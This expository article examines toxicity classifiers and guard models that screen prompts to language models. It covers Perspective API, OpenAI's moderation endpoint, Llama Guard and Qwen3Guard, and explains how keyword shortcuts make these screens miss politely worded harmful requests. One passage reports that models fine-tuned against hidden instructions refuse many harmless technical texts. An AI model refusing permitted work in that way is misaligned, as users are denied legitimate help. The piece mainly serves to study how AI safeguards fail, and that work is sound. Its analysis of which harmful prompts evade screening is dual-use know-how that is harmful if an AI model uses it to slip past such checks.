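# Toxicity classifiers that screen prompts to language models, and their reliance on explicit words

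## What a prompt classifier does and what toxicity means

A prompt classifier is a model that scores a user's prompt before a language model answers it, so that the service's operator can block the prompt, log it or pass it on. Operators add one because training a language model to refuse harmful requests works imperfectly, and because they may want stricter or looser rules than the model's developer chose. Toxicity classifiers, which do the related job of detecting rude, abusive or hateful language, already existed when chatbots spread. Engineers had trained most of them on online comments that people had labelled. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, called such moderation tools a reasonable starting point for screening prompts but explained why they fall short.

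A classifier trained on labels of how a text sounds tends to react to explicit toxic keywords: slurs, obscenities, violent words and other words that readers associate with toxicity even out of context. It therefore flags some harmless prompts that contain such words and misses some polite prompts that ask for help with something harmful. How often each error happens depends on the classifier, its training labels and the operator's threshold for flagging a prompt.

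### From prompt to decision

Slack, the workplace messaging service, documents a screen of this kind for its AI features. When an employee asks Slackbot, the built-in assistant, a question, Slack runs safety checks on the request before sending it to a language model, and it checks the model's answer as well. If the request fails, Slack may block or modify it, and the employee usually sees a generated reply that steers the conversation elsewhere. Slack's example is an employee who asks which colleague is the least productive, a question that contains nothing rude. Slackbot replies that it can't answer and might suggest a different question.

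Slack administrators choose among three settings for the content filters. Default targets prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. Maximum adds profiling of employees, for instance by performance or protected class. None turns these filters off but leaves Slack's other safeguards on. Slack offers the choice partly because the filters can interfere with legitimate work, such as asking about policy or searching for security information. The Default list mixes categories based on wording, such as violent language, with categories based on intent, such as illegal activity.

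Slack's administrators pick a setting by name, but OpenAI's *Moderation* shows the numbers that a classifier returns. It documents a free service that developers can build into their own products. The developer sends a text or an image and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, violence, self-harm and illicit advice. Each score expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it for violence but not for graphic violence. Whether content is flagged depends on a threshold, the score at which a classifier or its operator counts it as a hit.

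The developer decides what happens when the classifier flags a prompt. OpenAI suggests using the results for logging, routing and human review queues, and warns against treating a score as an automatic decision to block. If a developer requests moderation scores together with a generated answer, the model answers regardless of the scores, so stopping a prompt beforehand requires a separate call to the classifier. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the classifier, so developers may need to retune thresholds based on the old scores.

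### Comment scorers, moderation endpoints and guard models

Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered Perspective API, a long-established toxicity classifier, for free since 2017 to help publishers and platforms run their comment sections. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also scores insult, profanity, threat and a few other attributes separately. According to Conversation AI, the research initiative that created the models, the model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic. In a comment section, the score often goes to a person. For example, moderators who use Coral, a commenting system, see the toxicity probability in their queue and accept or reject the comment themselves.

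Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets its last day of service at 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests after February 2026, offers no direct help with migration, and cites lower demand for a standalone tool.

Much research depends on Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the service. Eighteen are critiques, and 83 test Perspective against other systems. Of the rest, 50 use it to measure online discourse, 29 to filter the text that language models learn from, and 61 to evaluate language models. One of the paper's main criticisms is that these uses can be circular. If a developer filters a model's training text with Perspective and then evaluates the model with it, the tool's errors go unnoticed in both steps.

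Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective's scores correspond neither to agreement among annotators nor to severity, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would object to the comment. They acknowledge in their position paper that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that nobody can inspect its closed competitors as closely. Before Perspective shuts down, they are releasing its scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that later tools can be compared with it.

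Moderation endpoints such as OpenAI's replace the single idea of toxicity with a list of categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI first released in 2022, describes an early model behind that endpoint. The model's top-level categories were sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, none of which covers a calm request for help with theft. The current list covers such a request under "illicit" and has a second category for illicit acts that involve violence or weapons. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes a September 2024 version of the model, and OpenAI's documentation still directs developers to the same line of models.

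A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned or instructed to judge prompts or answers against a list of hazards or a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, takes four inputs: a numbered list of hazards with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. The probability of the first word serves as a score, so an operator can set a threshold here as well. To make the model use the list, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated categories from it during training and changed the correct answer to "safe".

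They gave four reasons for building a new tool: existing moderation tools did not distinguish the user's part of a conversation from the assistant's, enforced one fixed policy, could not be fine-tuned, and ran on small models. None of these reasons concerns vocabulary, and the evidence on keywords comes from other sources.

Later guard models changed which verdicts are available and who sets the rules. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards from Alibaba that covers nine categories and 119 languages and dialects. These guards add a middle verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Operators can count controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that lets developers supply their own written policy. The model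 reads the policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and returns a conclusion.

OpenAI contrasts this with the traditional method, in which the classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from what the examples labeled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the unsafe examples share a vocabulary, the classifier can learn those words instead of the policy.

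OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy and reasons about it, and that this reasoning takes time and computing power. Internally, the company combines the two methods. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out content in the domain, and a reasoning model then reviews it. OpenAI tunes the first stage for high recall, which makes sense because the reasoning model never reviews a prompt that the classifiers miss.

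The guard models are current. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, evaluates Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, all from 2025, alongside older guards. *PGuard* (2026) proposes a newer design and still uses Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard as baselines.

### Toxicity and harmfulness

Jigsaw defines toxicity by how a text sounds and how it affects readers. It prefers the word to "abuse" and "hate speech" for what it calls practical and scientific reasons. Hartmann and colleagues criticize the definition even as a description of comment sections. They point to an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers on a site as well as driving others away.

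Unlike a comment in an online discussion, a prompt to a chatbot usually has no audience of other users, so swearing in it doesn't drive anyone away. Safety depends on harmfulness, meaning what an answer would enable the user or someone else to do. Toxicity and harmfulness vary independently, as four mild examples show. The examples are invented, except for the phrase "how to shoplift", which OpenAI's documentation uses to illustrate its illicit category.

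| | Harmless to answer | Harmful to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Rude wording** | "Why does this damn printer keep jamming?" | "Write something vile that I can send the idiot next door every day." |
| **Polite wording** | "Could you suggest a soup for a cold evening?" | "Could you please explain how to shoplift?" |

A classifier that looks only at tone gets the neighbour and soup examples right. It gets the printer and shoplifting examples wrong as a prompt classifier, but it may have made no mistake as a toxicity classifier, because a rude comment about a printer is still rude. Discourse, which makes forum software, describes a related effect in its guide to using Perspective, warning administrators that friendly swearing easily crosses the threshold on the standard toxicity model.

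In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) call a prompt toxic if it may lead a language model to produce a harmful response. The polite question about shoplifting is toxic by this definition but not by Jigsaw's. Readers of results for "toxicity detection" therefore have to check which definition the labels follow.

Guard models also judge tone. Llama Guard's category for violence and hate covers both statements that contain slurs and statements that could help people plan violence. Qwen3Guard's category of "unethical acts" includes offensive language and insults as well as extremism and defamation. An operator may well want to block all of these, but a single verdict of "unsafe" combines judgements about offensive language with judgements about harmful consequences, and a good average score can hide poor performance on one of them.

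### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are truly harmful. When an operator raises the threshold for flagging, the classifier flags fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless, so recall and the false positive rate both fall.

Precision depends on one more quantity, the rarity of harmful prompts. If *p* is the share of all prompts that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

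$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

An invented example shows how much *p* matters. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1 in 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful prompts but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 800 of the 10,790 flagged prompts are harmful, so precision is about 7%. For even half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.08%.

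Real rates can be lower than 1 in 1,000, at least for single categories. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At a rate of 0.04%, with everything else as in the example, the classifier would catch 320 prompts and raise 9,996 false alarms, for a precision of about 3%. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) quotes a similar OpenAI estimate, though of something slightly different, that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Neither self-harm figure gives the overall share of harmful prompts, because other categories add to it and many people who write about self-harm are asking for nothing harmful.

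Harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones, so Hu and colleagues consider a false positive rate of 5% unacceptable in practice and test classifiers at 0.1% and below. The example also assumes a high recall of 80%. At a false positive rate of 1%, they measured about 50% for the original Llama Guard on one set of real chatbot prompts. The effect of these errors depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Sending 10,790 prompts out of a million to a second, slower model takes a modest amount of extra computation, but blocking them would reject 9,990 harmless prompts to stop 800 harmful ones.

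A comparison between two classifiers means little unless both run at comparable thresholds. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) therefore sets every classifier to the same false positive rate before comparing what each one misses. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of model. The largest Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, which use the same weights and differ only in how they treat controversial prompts. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot prompts, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. On Aegis, a benchmark whose labels fit a stricter reading, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

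An operator cannot read any of these error rates off a dashboard. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production screen for AI agents that logs each decision with the policy version, the delay and the outcome, and cautions that the rates of allowing and blocking are not estimates of error. The invented service, for example, flags 1.08% of its traffic. If its classifier stopped catching harmful prompts altogether but kept raising the same false alarms, it would still flag 1.00%, and ordinary weekly variation could hide the drop. To measure recall, somebody has to sample prompts, including ones the classifier passed, and decide which are harmful.

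## How training labels tie toxicity to particular words

A toxicity classifier learns whatever pattern best reproduces people's decisions about which texts are toxic. For English, many of those decisions come from two collections of comments that Jigsaw labelled, one from Wikipedia discussions and the other from Civil Comments, a service that hosted comment sections for news sites. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) lists six English datasets, of which these two are by far the largest. Jigsaw's data has also been used in screening prompts. According to Markov and colleagues, OpenAI trained its early moderation model partly on Jigsaw's toxic comments.

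### What the annotators saw and answered

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) began the Wikipedia collection with *Ex Machina*. They extracted 63 million comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and each other's work, and paid crowd workers to label about 116,000 of them. The workers answered "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They could also mark an attack as aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, a report or quotation of someone else's attack, or another kind. The study did not use these categories, so a comment that quoted an insult could receive the same label as one that insulted someone.

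The researchers tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is sensible, but it may favour abuse that anyone recognises at a glance. Even so, agreement reached only 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity.

At least ten workers judged each comment, and Wulczyn and colleagues turned the votes into a label in two ways. If seven of ten workers saw an attack, the majority label was "attack" and the proportional label was 0.7. Classifiers trained on the proportional labels did slightly better, even at predicting the majority label. For later versions of the data, Jigsaw asked about toxicity, as Perspective API defines it, instead of personal attacks.

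Civil Comments closed in 2017 and released its archive. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the archive contains about two million comments written on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers rate 1.8 million of these comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Each comment's label is the share of raters who found it toxic. In Jigsaw's documentation, a comment counts as toxic if that share is at least one half, and 8% of the comments meet that threshold.

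According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten people usually rated each comment, but more than 100 rated some. Other comments had very few raters. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), an audit of three datasets, cites a comment that got a toxicity score of 0.33 from a single vote. The audit also found that annotators had given similar texts different labels. A classifier trained on the share of raters who called a comment toxic cannot distinguish a 0.33 based on three people from a 0.33 based on thirty.

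None of these raters saw the conversation. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the reply "Keep the hell out". A moderator who saw only the reply would probably call it toxic, but the previous post had asked for the title of a "hell out" movie.

To see how often context matters, Xenos and colleagues showed new raters 10,000 posts from Civil Comments together with the post before each one. The toxicity score fell for 24.3% of posts and rose for 9.6%, but the yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7%. Some of the score changes are probably noise, since the score is the share of raters who called a post toxic, and five new raters cannot reproduce a share such as one in ten. In an earlier test on 250 Wikipedia comments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that context changed 5.2% of the labels. About one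 label in twenty therefore changed in each test, but the changes were more often to toxic for the Wikipedia comments and to non-toxic for the news comments.

Jigsaw asked raters about tone, which they can judge from the text alone for most comments. The resulting labels record how a text sounds, not what its author wants. Raters did not have to consider what would happen if someone granted the author's request, because comments seldom contain requests.

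### How the search for toxic comments selects the words

Toxic comments are rare, so a random sample contains too few of them to train on. Annotators found attacks in 0.9% of 37,611 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of the added comments and 11.7% of the whole collection, about thirteen times the rate in the random sample.

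Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets to see how the method of collecting texts affected the kind of abuse they contained. They counted an abusive text as explicit if it contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. Explicit texts made up 76.9% of the abuse in an extended version of the Wikipedia collection and 75.9% in a Twitter dataset, both of which started from a random sample. The share was much lower, between 32.7% and 51.3%, in three datasets whose makers had focused their search on particular topics.

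Searching by keyword fills the toxic class with explicit words when the keywords are themselves abusive, but other keywords may not have this effect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, describe a Twitter dataset whose makers started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech. Annotators called 19,190 of the 24,783 tweets offensive and another 1,430 hate speech. Only 4,163, or 17%, were neither, so the dataset gives a classifier few examples of the listed terms in innocent use.

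When training data is collected using topic keywords, a classifier can learn to associate those topics with abuse. One widely used Twitter dataset contains many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and many of those are sexist. The ten words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labeled 70% of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were.

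Here "football" is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to capture. An author's style can also be a shortcut, since one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the same dataset. Scores on held-out tweets do not reveal such shortcuts, because those tweets come from the same search. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from the training and test data, the classifier's F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7.

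But their six datasets came from different sites, which could explain some of the differences. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, repeated the comparison within each of Jigsaw's two collections, drawing some subsets at random and others by topic words. Abuse was again harder to detect in the topic samples, but the sampling method mattered less than before and the source of the text mattered more. They could only sample from what earlier collectors had gathered, which probably narrowed the contrast between random and topic samples.

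Razo and Kübler also cast doubt on the lexicon. Three native speakers reviewed the 551 abusive entries in its base version, and the vetted list kept 151. They considered words such as "aloof" and "gossip" inoffensive. Wiegand and colleagues had called their figures for explicit abuse lower bounds because any lexicon misses some abusive words, but including inoffensive words can also inflate the figures. The ranking of the datasets is more reliable than the 76.9% figure.

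The figures also don't show why explicit abuse dominates the nearly random samples. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that it may be the most common kind online, or that annotators may notice it more readily. If the second explanation is right, some politely worded abuse is labeled "not toxic" in the training data, and the classifier learns to pass it. *Implicitly abusive language*, a later position paper by Wiegand, argues that existing datasets make abuse without abusive words hard to learn and that their design needs to change.

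### Identity terms and dialect

Toxicity classifiers can learn to associate inoffensive words with toxicity. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined Jigsaw's own early models after noticing that the models gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the 127,820 Wikipedia comments used to train those models, "gay" appeared in 3% of the comments labeled toxic but only 0.5% of comments overall.

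About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data has the same proportion, one can estimate how likely a comment containing a particular word is to be toxic. The last column is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
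|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

If a classifier could use only the fact that a comment contained "gay", its best guess would be that the comment was toxic. This is because people often used the word as an insult on Wikipedia's discussion pages, not because the raters made mistakes.

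The Civil Comments data show a milder version of the pattern. Borkan and colleagues had people mark which identities a comment mentioned, so the counts include phrases such as "same-sex marriage" as well as single words. Raters found 28.4% of comments mentioning homosexual people toxic, compared with 22.8% for heterosexual people, 15.0% for men and 8% for all comments. People therefore seem to discuss almost any identity more harshly than other subjects. Still, more than 70% of the comments mentioning homosexual people were not toxic.

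Labels reflect both the dialect of the texts and how raters interpret it. Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary or friendly. In the dataset built from hate speech terms, that probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier they trained on the dataset wrongly classified 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Because the dialect estimate relies on vocabulary, the correlation is partly between words and labels.

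The tweets in dialect may still have been ruder, so Sap and colleagues tested whether labels changed when the text stayed the same. They gave the same 1,351 tweets to three groups of annotators. The first group saw only the tweet, the second was also told its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. The first group called 42.5% of the tweets in dialect offensive to someone, the second 33.1% and the third 30.1%. The labels therefore partly reflected what annotators assumed about the speaker. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

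Later work has kept the individual judgements instead of averaging them. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) drew 25,500 posts from Civil Comments, a third of which mention African Americans and another third LGBTQ people, and had annotators from different identity groups rate them again. Google released all 382,500 ratings, fifteen per comment, so a developer can check whose judgement a label reflects.

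### The weight of a word

The link between a word and a label can be given a number. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Define the weight of a word *x* as the change that its presence makes in the logarithm of the odds that a text is toxic:

$$w(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid x)}{P(\text{not toxic}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{not toxic})} = \log\frac{P(x\mid \text{toxic})}{P(x\mid \text{not toxic})}$$

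The second equality is Bayes' rule, so the weight depends only on how much more often the word occurs in toxic texts than in others. A word that is equally common in both has a weight of zero, however unpleasant it is.

An early version of OpenAI's moderation model could classify the phrase "all immigrants" by itself as hateful. Markov and colleagues found 21 texts in the training data that contained the phrase. Annotators had labelled 17 of them undesired and 4 safe, and the researchers gave this imbalance as a possible reason. One of the safe texts warned that people who threaten to kill all immigrants go to jail.

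Suppose that 10% of all training texts are undesired. The odds for a text picked at random are then 1/9, and the odds for a text with the phrase are 17/4, or 4.25. The phrase multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{17/4}{1/9} \approx 38$$

which is a weight of about 3.6 in natural logarithms.

The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Markov and colleagues found undesired content in 3.4% of randomly sampled production traffic and in about 40% of the samples that the model helped them select for labelling. The factor would be about 121 with the first base rate and about 6 with the second. The 21 texts come from a set that other researchers wrote by hand to test hate speech detectors, so the ratio of 17 to 4 reflects that set's design and not how people write about immigrants. Small counts also make such weights sensitive to a few labels. If annotators had labelled three of the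 17 texts safe, the factor would have been 18 instead of 38.

Removing the phrase's weight takes more examples than creating it did. If 10% of all texts are undesired, the phrase becomes neutral only when it appears in nine safe texts for each undesired one. The training data had 17 undesired texts with the phrase and 4 safe ones, so it would need 149 more safe ones.

### A rule that works on comments and fails on prompts

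Suppose that 10% of the comments on a site are toxic, and that words from a list of explicit toxic keywords appear in 90% of the toxic comments and 2% of the others. A classifier that flags every comment with a listed word and ignores everything else would be 97.2% accurate. Out of 1,000 comments, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 toxic ones and correctly pass 882 of the other 900.

Suppose an operator uses the same rule to screen prompts to a chatbot, and 7% of the prompts are harmful. People can ask for dangerous help in ordinary language, so suppose only 10% of the harmful prompts contain a listed word, compared with 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 prompts, the rule flags 70 of the 700 harmful ones and 186 of the 9,300 harmless ones.

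| | Comments | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 91.8% |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |
| Precision | 83% | 27% |
| Factor by which a listed word multiplies the odds | 45 | 5 |
| Chance that a text without a listed word is toxic or harmful | 1.1% | 6.5% |

The accuracy of 91.8% looks respectable until one notices that a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 93%.

A listed word in a prompt multiplies the odds of harm by five, but the absence of one gives the operator almost no evidence that the prompt is harmless. A prompt without a listed word has a 6.5% chance of being harmful, against 7% for the average prompt. The absence of a listed word is more informative in comments, since a comment without one is one-ninth as likely to be toxic as the average comment.

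### Why training leads to the shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. The loss for each text is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. In the invented comment section, a classifier that ignores the text and always predicts a 10% chance of toxicity has an average loss of 0.325. A classifier that checks only whether a comment contains a listed word, and predicts the true rate of toxicity for each group, has an average loss of 0.104, about two thirds lower.

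To reduce the remaining errors, the classifier has to learn about sarcasm, quotation and insinuation from the 28 comments in every thousand that the word rule gets wrong. Some of those 28 labels may be dubious. The two context experiments suggest that seeing the previous post changes about one label in twenty, or 50 in every thousand, which is more than the word rule gets wrong. A more perceptive classifier might therefore score hardly any better on labels made without that context.

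Jigsaw's researchers gave much the same explanation for their own models. Borkan and colleagues write that machine learning systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels, unless something constrains them. Dixon and colleagues add that their networks could take context into account. But the training data contained too few friendly comments with the word "gay" to produce an error signal that would have forced the networks to distinguish an insult from a self-description.

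Real comments come close to the invented case in only one of Jigsaw's two collections. Wulczyn and colleagues' best classifier for Wikipedia used only short sequences of characters, without their positions in the comment. It ranked a random attack above a random harmless comment about 97% of the time, and it did as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers. Sequences of characters worked better than whole words, probably because they handle misspellings, which are common in expletives.

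Razo and Kübler later trained a word-based classifier on subsets of 20,000 comments. On Wikipedia it found 53% of the toxic comments, and 85% of its flags were correct. On Civil Comments it found only 23%, and 66% of its flags were correct. Explicit words therefore predict the label much less well on the news sites in Civil Comments than on Wikipedia, so a classifier trained on Civil Comments can improve more by learning other features.

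Large pretrained models can also have this problem. They have been trained on enough text to learn that "all immigrants" is not an insult, but fine-tuning does not necessarily produce a classifier that uses that knowledge. If two rules fit the labelled examples equally well, they have the same loss, so the labels don't favour the rule the developers intended. OpenAI's moderation model started from a GPT model pretrained on a large body of text, and it still gave "all immigrants" too high a hate score. It also gave high hate scores to texts containing "#". Markov and colleagues suspect that this happened because many of the hateful training examples came from academic collections of tweets.

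Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report a similar problem in language models with seven to eight billion parameters that developers had fine-tuned to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. They argue that if the attacks in the training data share certain words, the model can reduce its loss by reacting to those words. They tested this on 61 harmless technical texts with phrases such as "override timeout settings". The two original models refused none, while four fine-tuned versions refused between 25% and 71%.

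Vocabulary may not explain all of the refusals. Two of the four fine-tuned versions also refused nearly half of a set of ordinary tasks before reading any outside text, so Li and Zhao could partly be measuring a general tendency to refuse. A version that Meta trained itself refused almost no harmless content, but the reported rate of 0.2% is too low to come from 61 texts, so a direct comparison is unsafe. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning does not have to produce a keyword rule.

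### When a keyword is good evidence

It is still reasonable for a toxicity classifier to react to slurs and obscenities. Insults are part of what makes a comment in a comment section rude, so a classifier that ignored them would be worse at detecting rude comments. In the nearly random Twitter dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse are almost all slurs, obscenities or insults. When OpenAI reduced training texts to the few tokens that kept its model's score high, it judged about 97% of those tokens to be truly unsafe.

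Whether a word counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is used to detect. "Football" is a shortcut even in the dataset where it predicts abuse, because nobody asked the people labelling those tweets about sport. "Gay" is also a shortcut. An obscenity is legitimate evidence when the label concerns rudeness, but it becomes a shortcut when someone uses the same classifier, unchanged, to decide whether a prompt is harmful.

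The formula for a word's weight compares how often the word occurs in the texts that the operator wants to catch with how often it occurs in the rest, and either frequency can change. In the invented example, the target changed from rude comments to harmful requests, and the share of target texts with a listed word fell from 90% to 10%. A new population can change the frequency in the other texts even if the target stays the same. If the comment section serves a community in which 20% of the friendly messages contain a listed word instead of 2%, the factor falls from 45 to 4.5 and precision from 83% to 33%, while recall remains at 90%. Sap and colleagues' results on dialect look like this kind of change. A different base rate also affects precision, but it doesn't change the word's weight.

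In OpenAI's comparison of its model with Perspective API, each classifier did better than the other on labels close to those it was trained on. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's model 0.93 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. On texts that OpenAI had labelled for violence under its own definitions, Perspective scored 0.52 and OpenAI's model 0.74. The comparison covers whole classifiers, so it does not show how much of the difference is due to vocabulary.

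Keywords remain useful in a prompt classifier, since a factor of five is still evidence, and a system that sends flagged prompts to a slower model can make good use of it. But keywords don help detect harmful prompts that contain none of them. In the example, these make up 630 of the 700 harmful prompts, and a classifier that has learned only the words labels them all safe.

### What the statistics cannot settle

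These calculations describe the training data, and a trained classifier need not follow them. A word's weight, as defined above, is based on that word alone. A simple method called naive Bayes adds up such weights as if words occurred independently, so it would give "all immigrants" its full weight. Most classifiers instead fit all features together. If every undesired text with the phrase also contained an openly hostile word, and none of the safe ones did, a classifier could fit all 21 texts using the hostile words alone, giving the phrase no weight.

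How much a classifier relies on particular words depends on its labels, architecture, pretraining and the rest of its data, including any counterexamples its developers added, as OpenAI did with synthetic texts. Two classifiers with identical scores on held-out comments may differ greatly in this reliance, and the difference may appear only on texts unlike those comments.

Outsiders usually cannot do even the first half of the calculation for commercial services. So much of this evidence concerns Jigsaw because it published its comments and its raters' votes. OpenAI published a small labelled sample of public and model-generated text, but withheld the test data that contained production traffic for privacy and legal reasons. To learn how strongly a classifier like OpenAI's reacts to a word, outsiders have to examine its scores.

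## What inspection of trained classifiers shows about the words they use

Researchers with access to a trained classifier can change a text, score it again and see which words the score depends on. The simplest change is to delete words.

### Deleting words until the score falls

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, described a procedure called input reduction. It first measures the importance of each word by deleting it and noting how far the model's confidence in its verdict falls. For a text *x* with the verdict *y*, the importance of the word $x_i$ is

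$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where *f* is the confidence and $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. The procedure then deletes the least important word for good, measures the remaining words again, and continues for as long as the verdict holds. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags "You idiot, you've parked across my drive again". If it still flags the text when only "idiot" is left, that word is enough for a flag.

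In 2022, Markov and colleagues applied input reduction to the training texts of OpenAI's moderation model. They deleted tokens (words or pieces of words) until the score dropped below 0.8. The average text shrank from 722.3 characters to 15.9, enough for two or three words. They compared the remaining tokens with the output of outside moderation services and with keyword rules, and inferred that about 97% were unsafe. They reviewed the other 3% by hand and found full stops that contributed to the score, pieces of misspelled words, and long remnants close to the original text, which suggested that the model had memorised some of its training data.

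OpenAI's researchers concluded that the model was using the correct features most of the time. They had reason to check, because the same model had reacted to "#" and to "all immigrants". But the result also means that a few explicit words were enough to keep the score at 0.8 after about 98% of the average text was removed, including most of what could show who was speaking and why. Both readings can be true, because a word can be offensive and also be enough by itself to trigger a flag. The 97% figure doesn't help to choose between them, since a keyword rule will label a keyword unsafe whether the writer was using it or quoting it.

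A word is sufficient for a flag if the classifier flags any text that contains it. It is necessary if removing it from a flagged text removes the flag. Input reduction finds words that are sufficient, at least when no other words are present. Two invented classifiers show the difference for a text with two suspicious words.

| The text contains | Score if either word is enough | Score if both words are needed |
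|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One of them | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the first classifier, input reduction leaves a single word. Yet deleting that word from the full text wouldn't lower the score, because the other word would keep it at 0.9. The 15.9 characters left for OpenAI therefore don't show that the flags depended on those particular words. A text of 700 characters may contain several phrases that could each have kept the score up, and input reduction leaves only one of them.

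Scores on such short remnants can also mislead. Feng and colleagues developed the procedure on other tasks, where the remaining words often made no sense. One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage about Tesla with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was just "did". On a measure of overlap with the correct answer, people scored 81 with the full questions and 32 with the shortened ones. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' behaviour to overconfidence, since nobody had trained them to be unsure about fragments. OpenAI's remnants were mostly recognisable as unsafe words, so they are more informative than "did", but a model's score for three isolated words may still not show how it weighed them in the full text.

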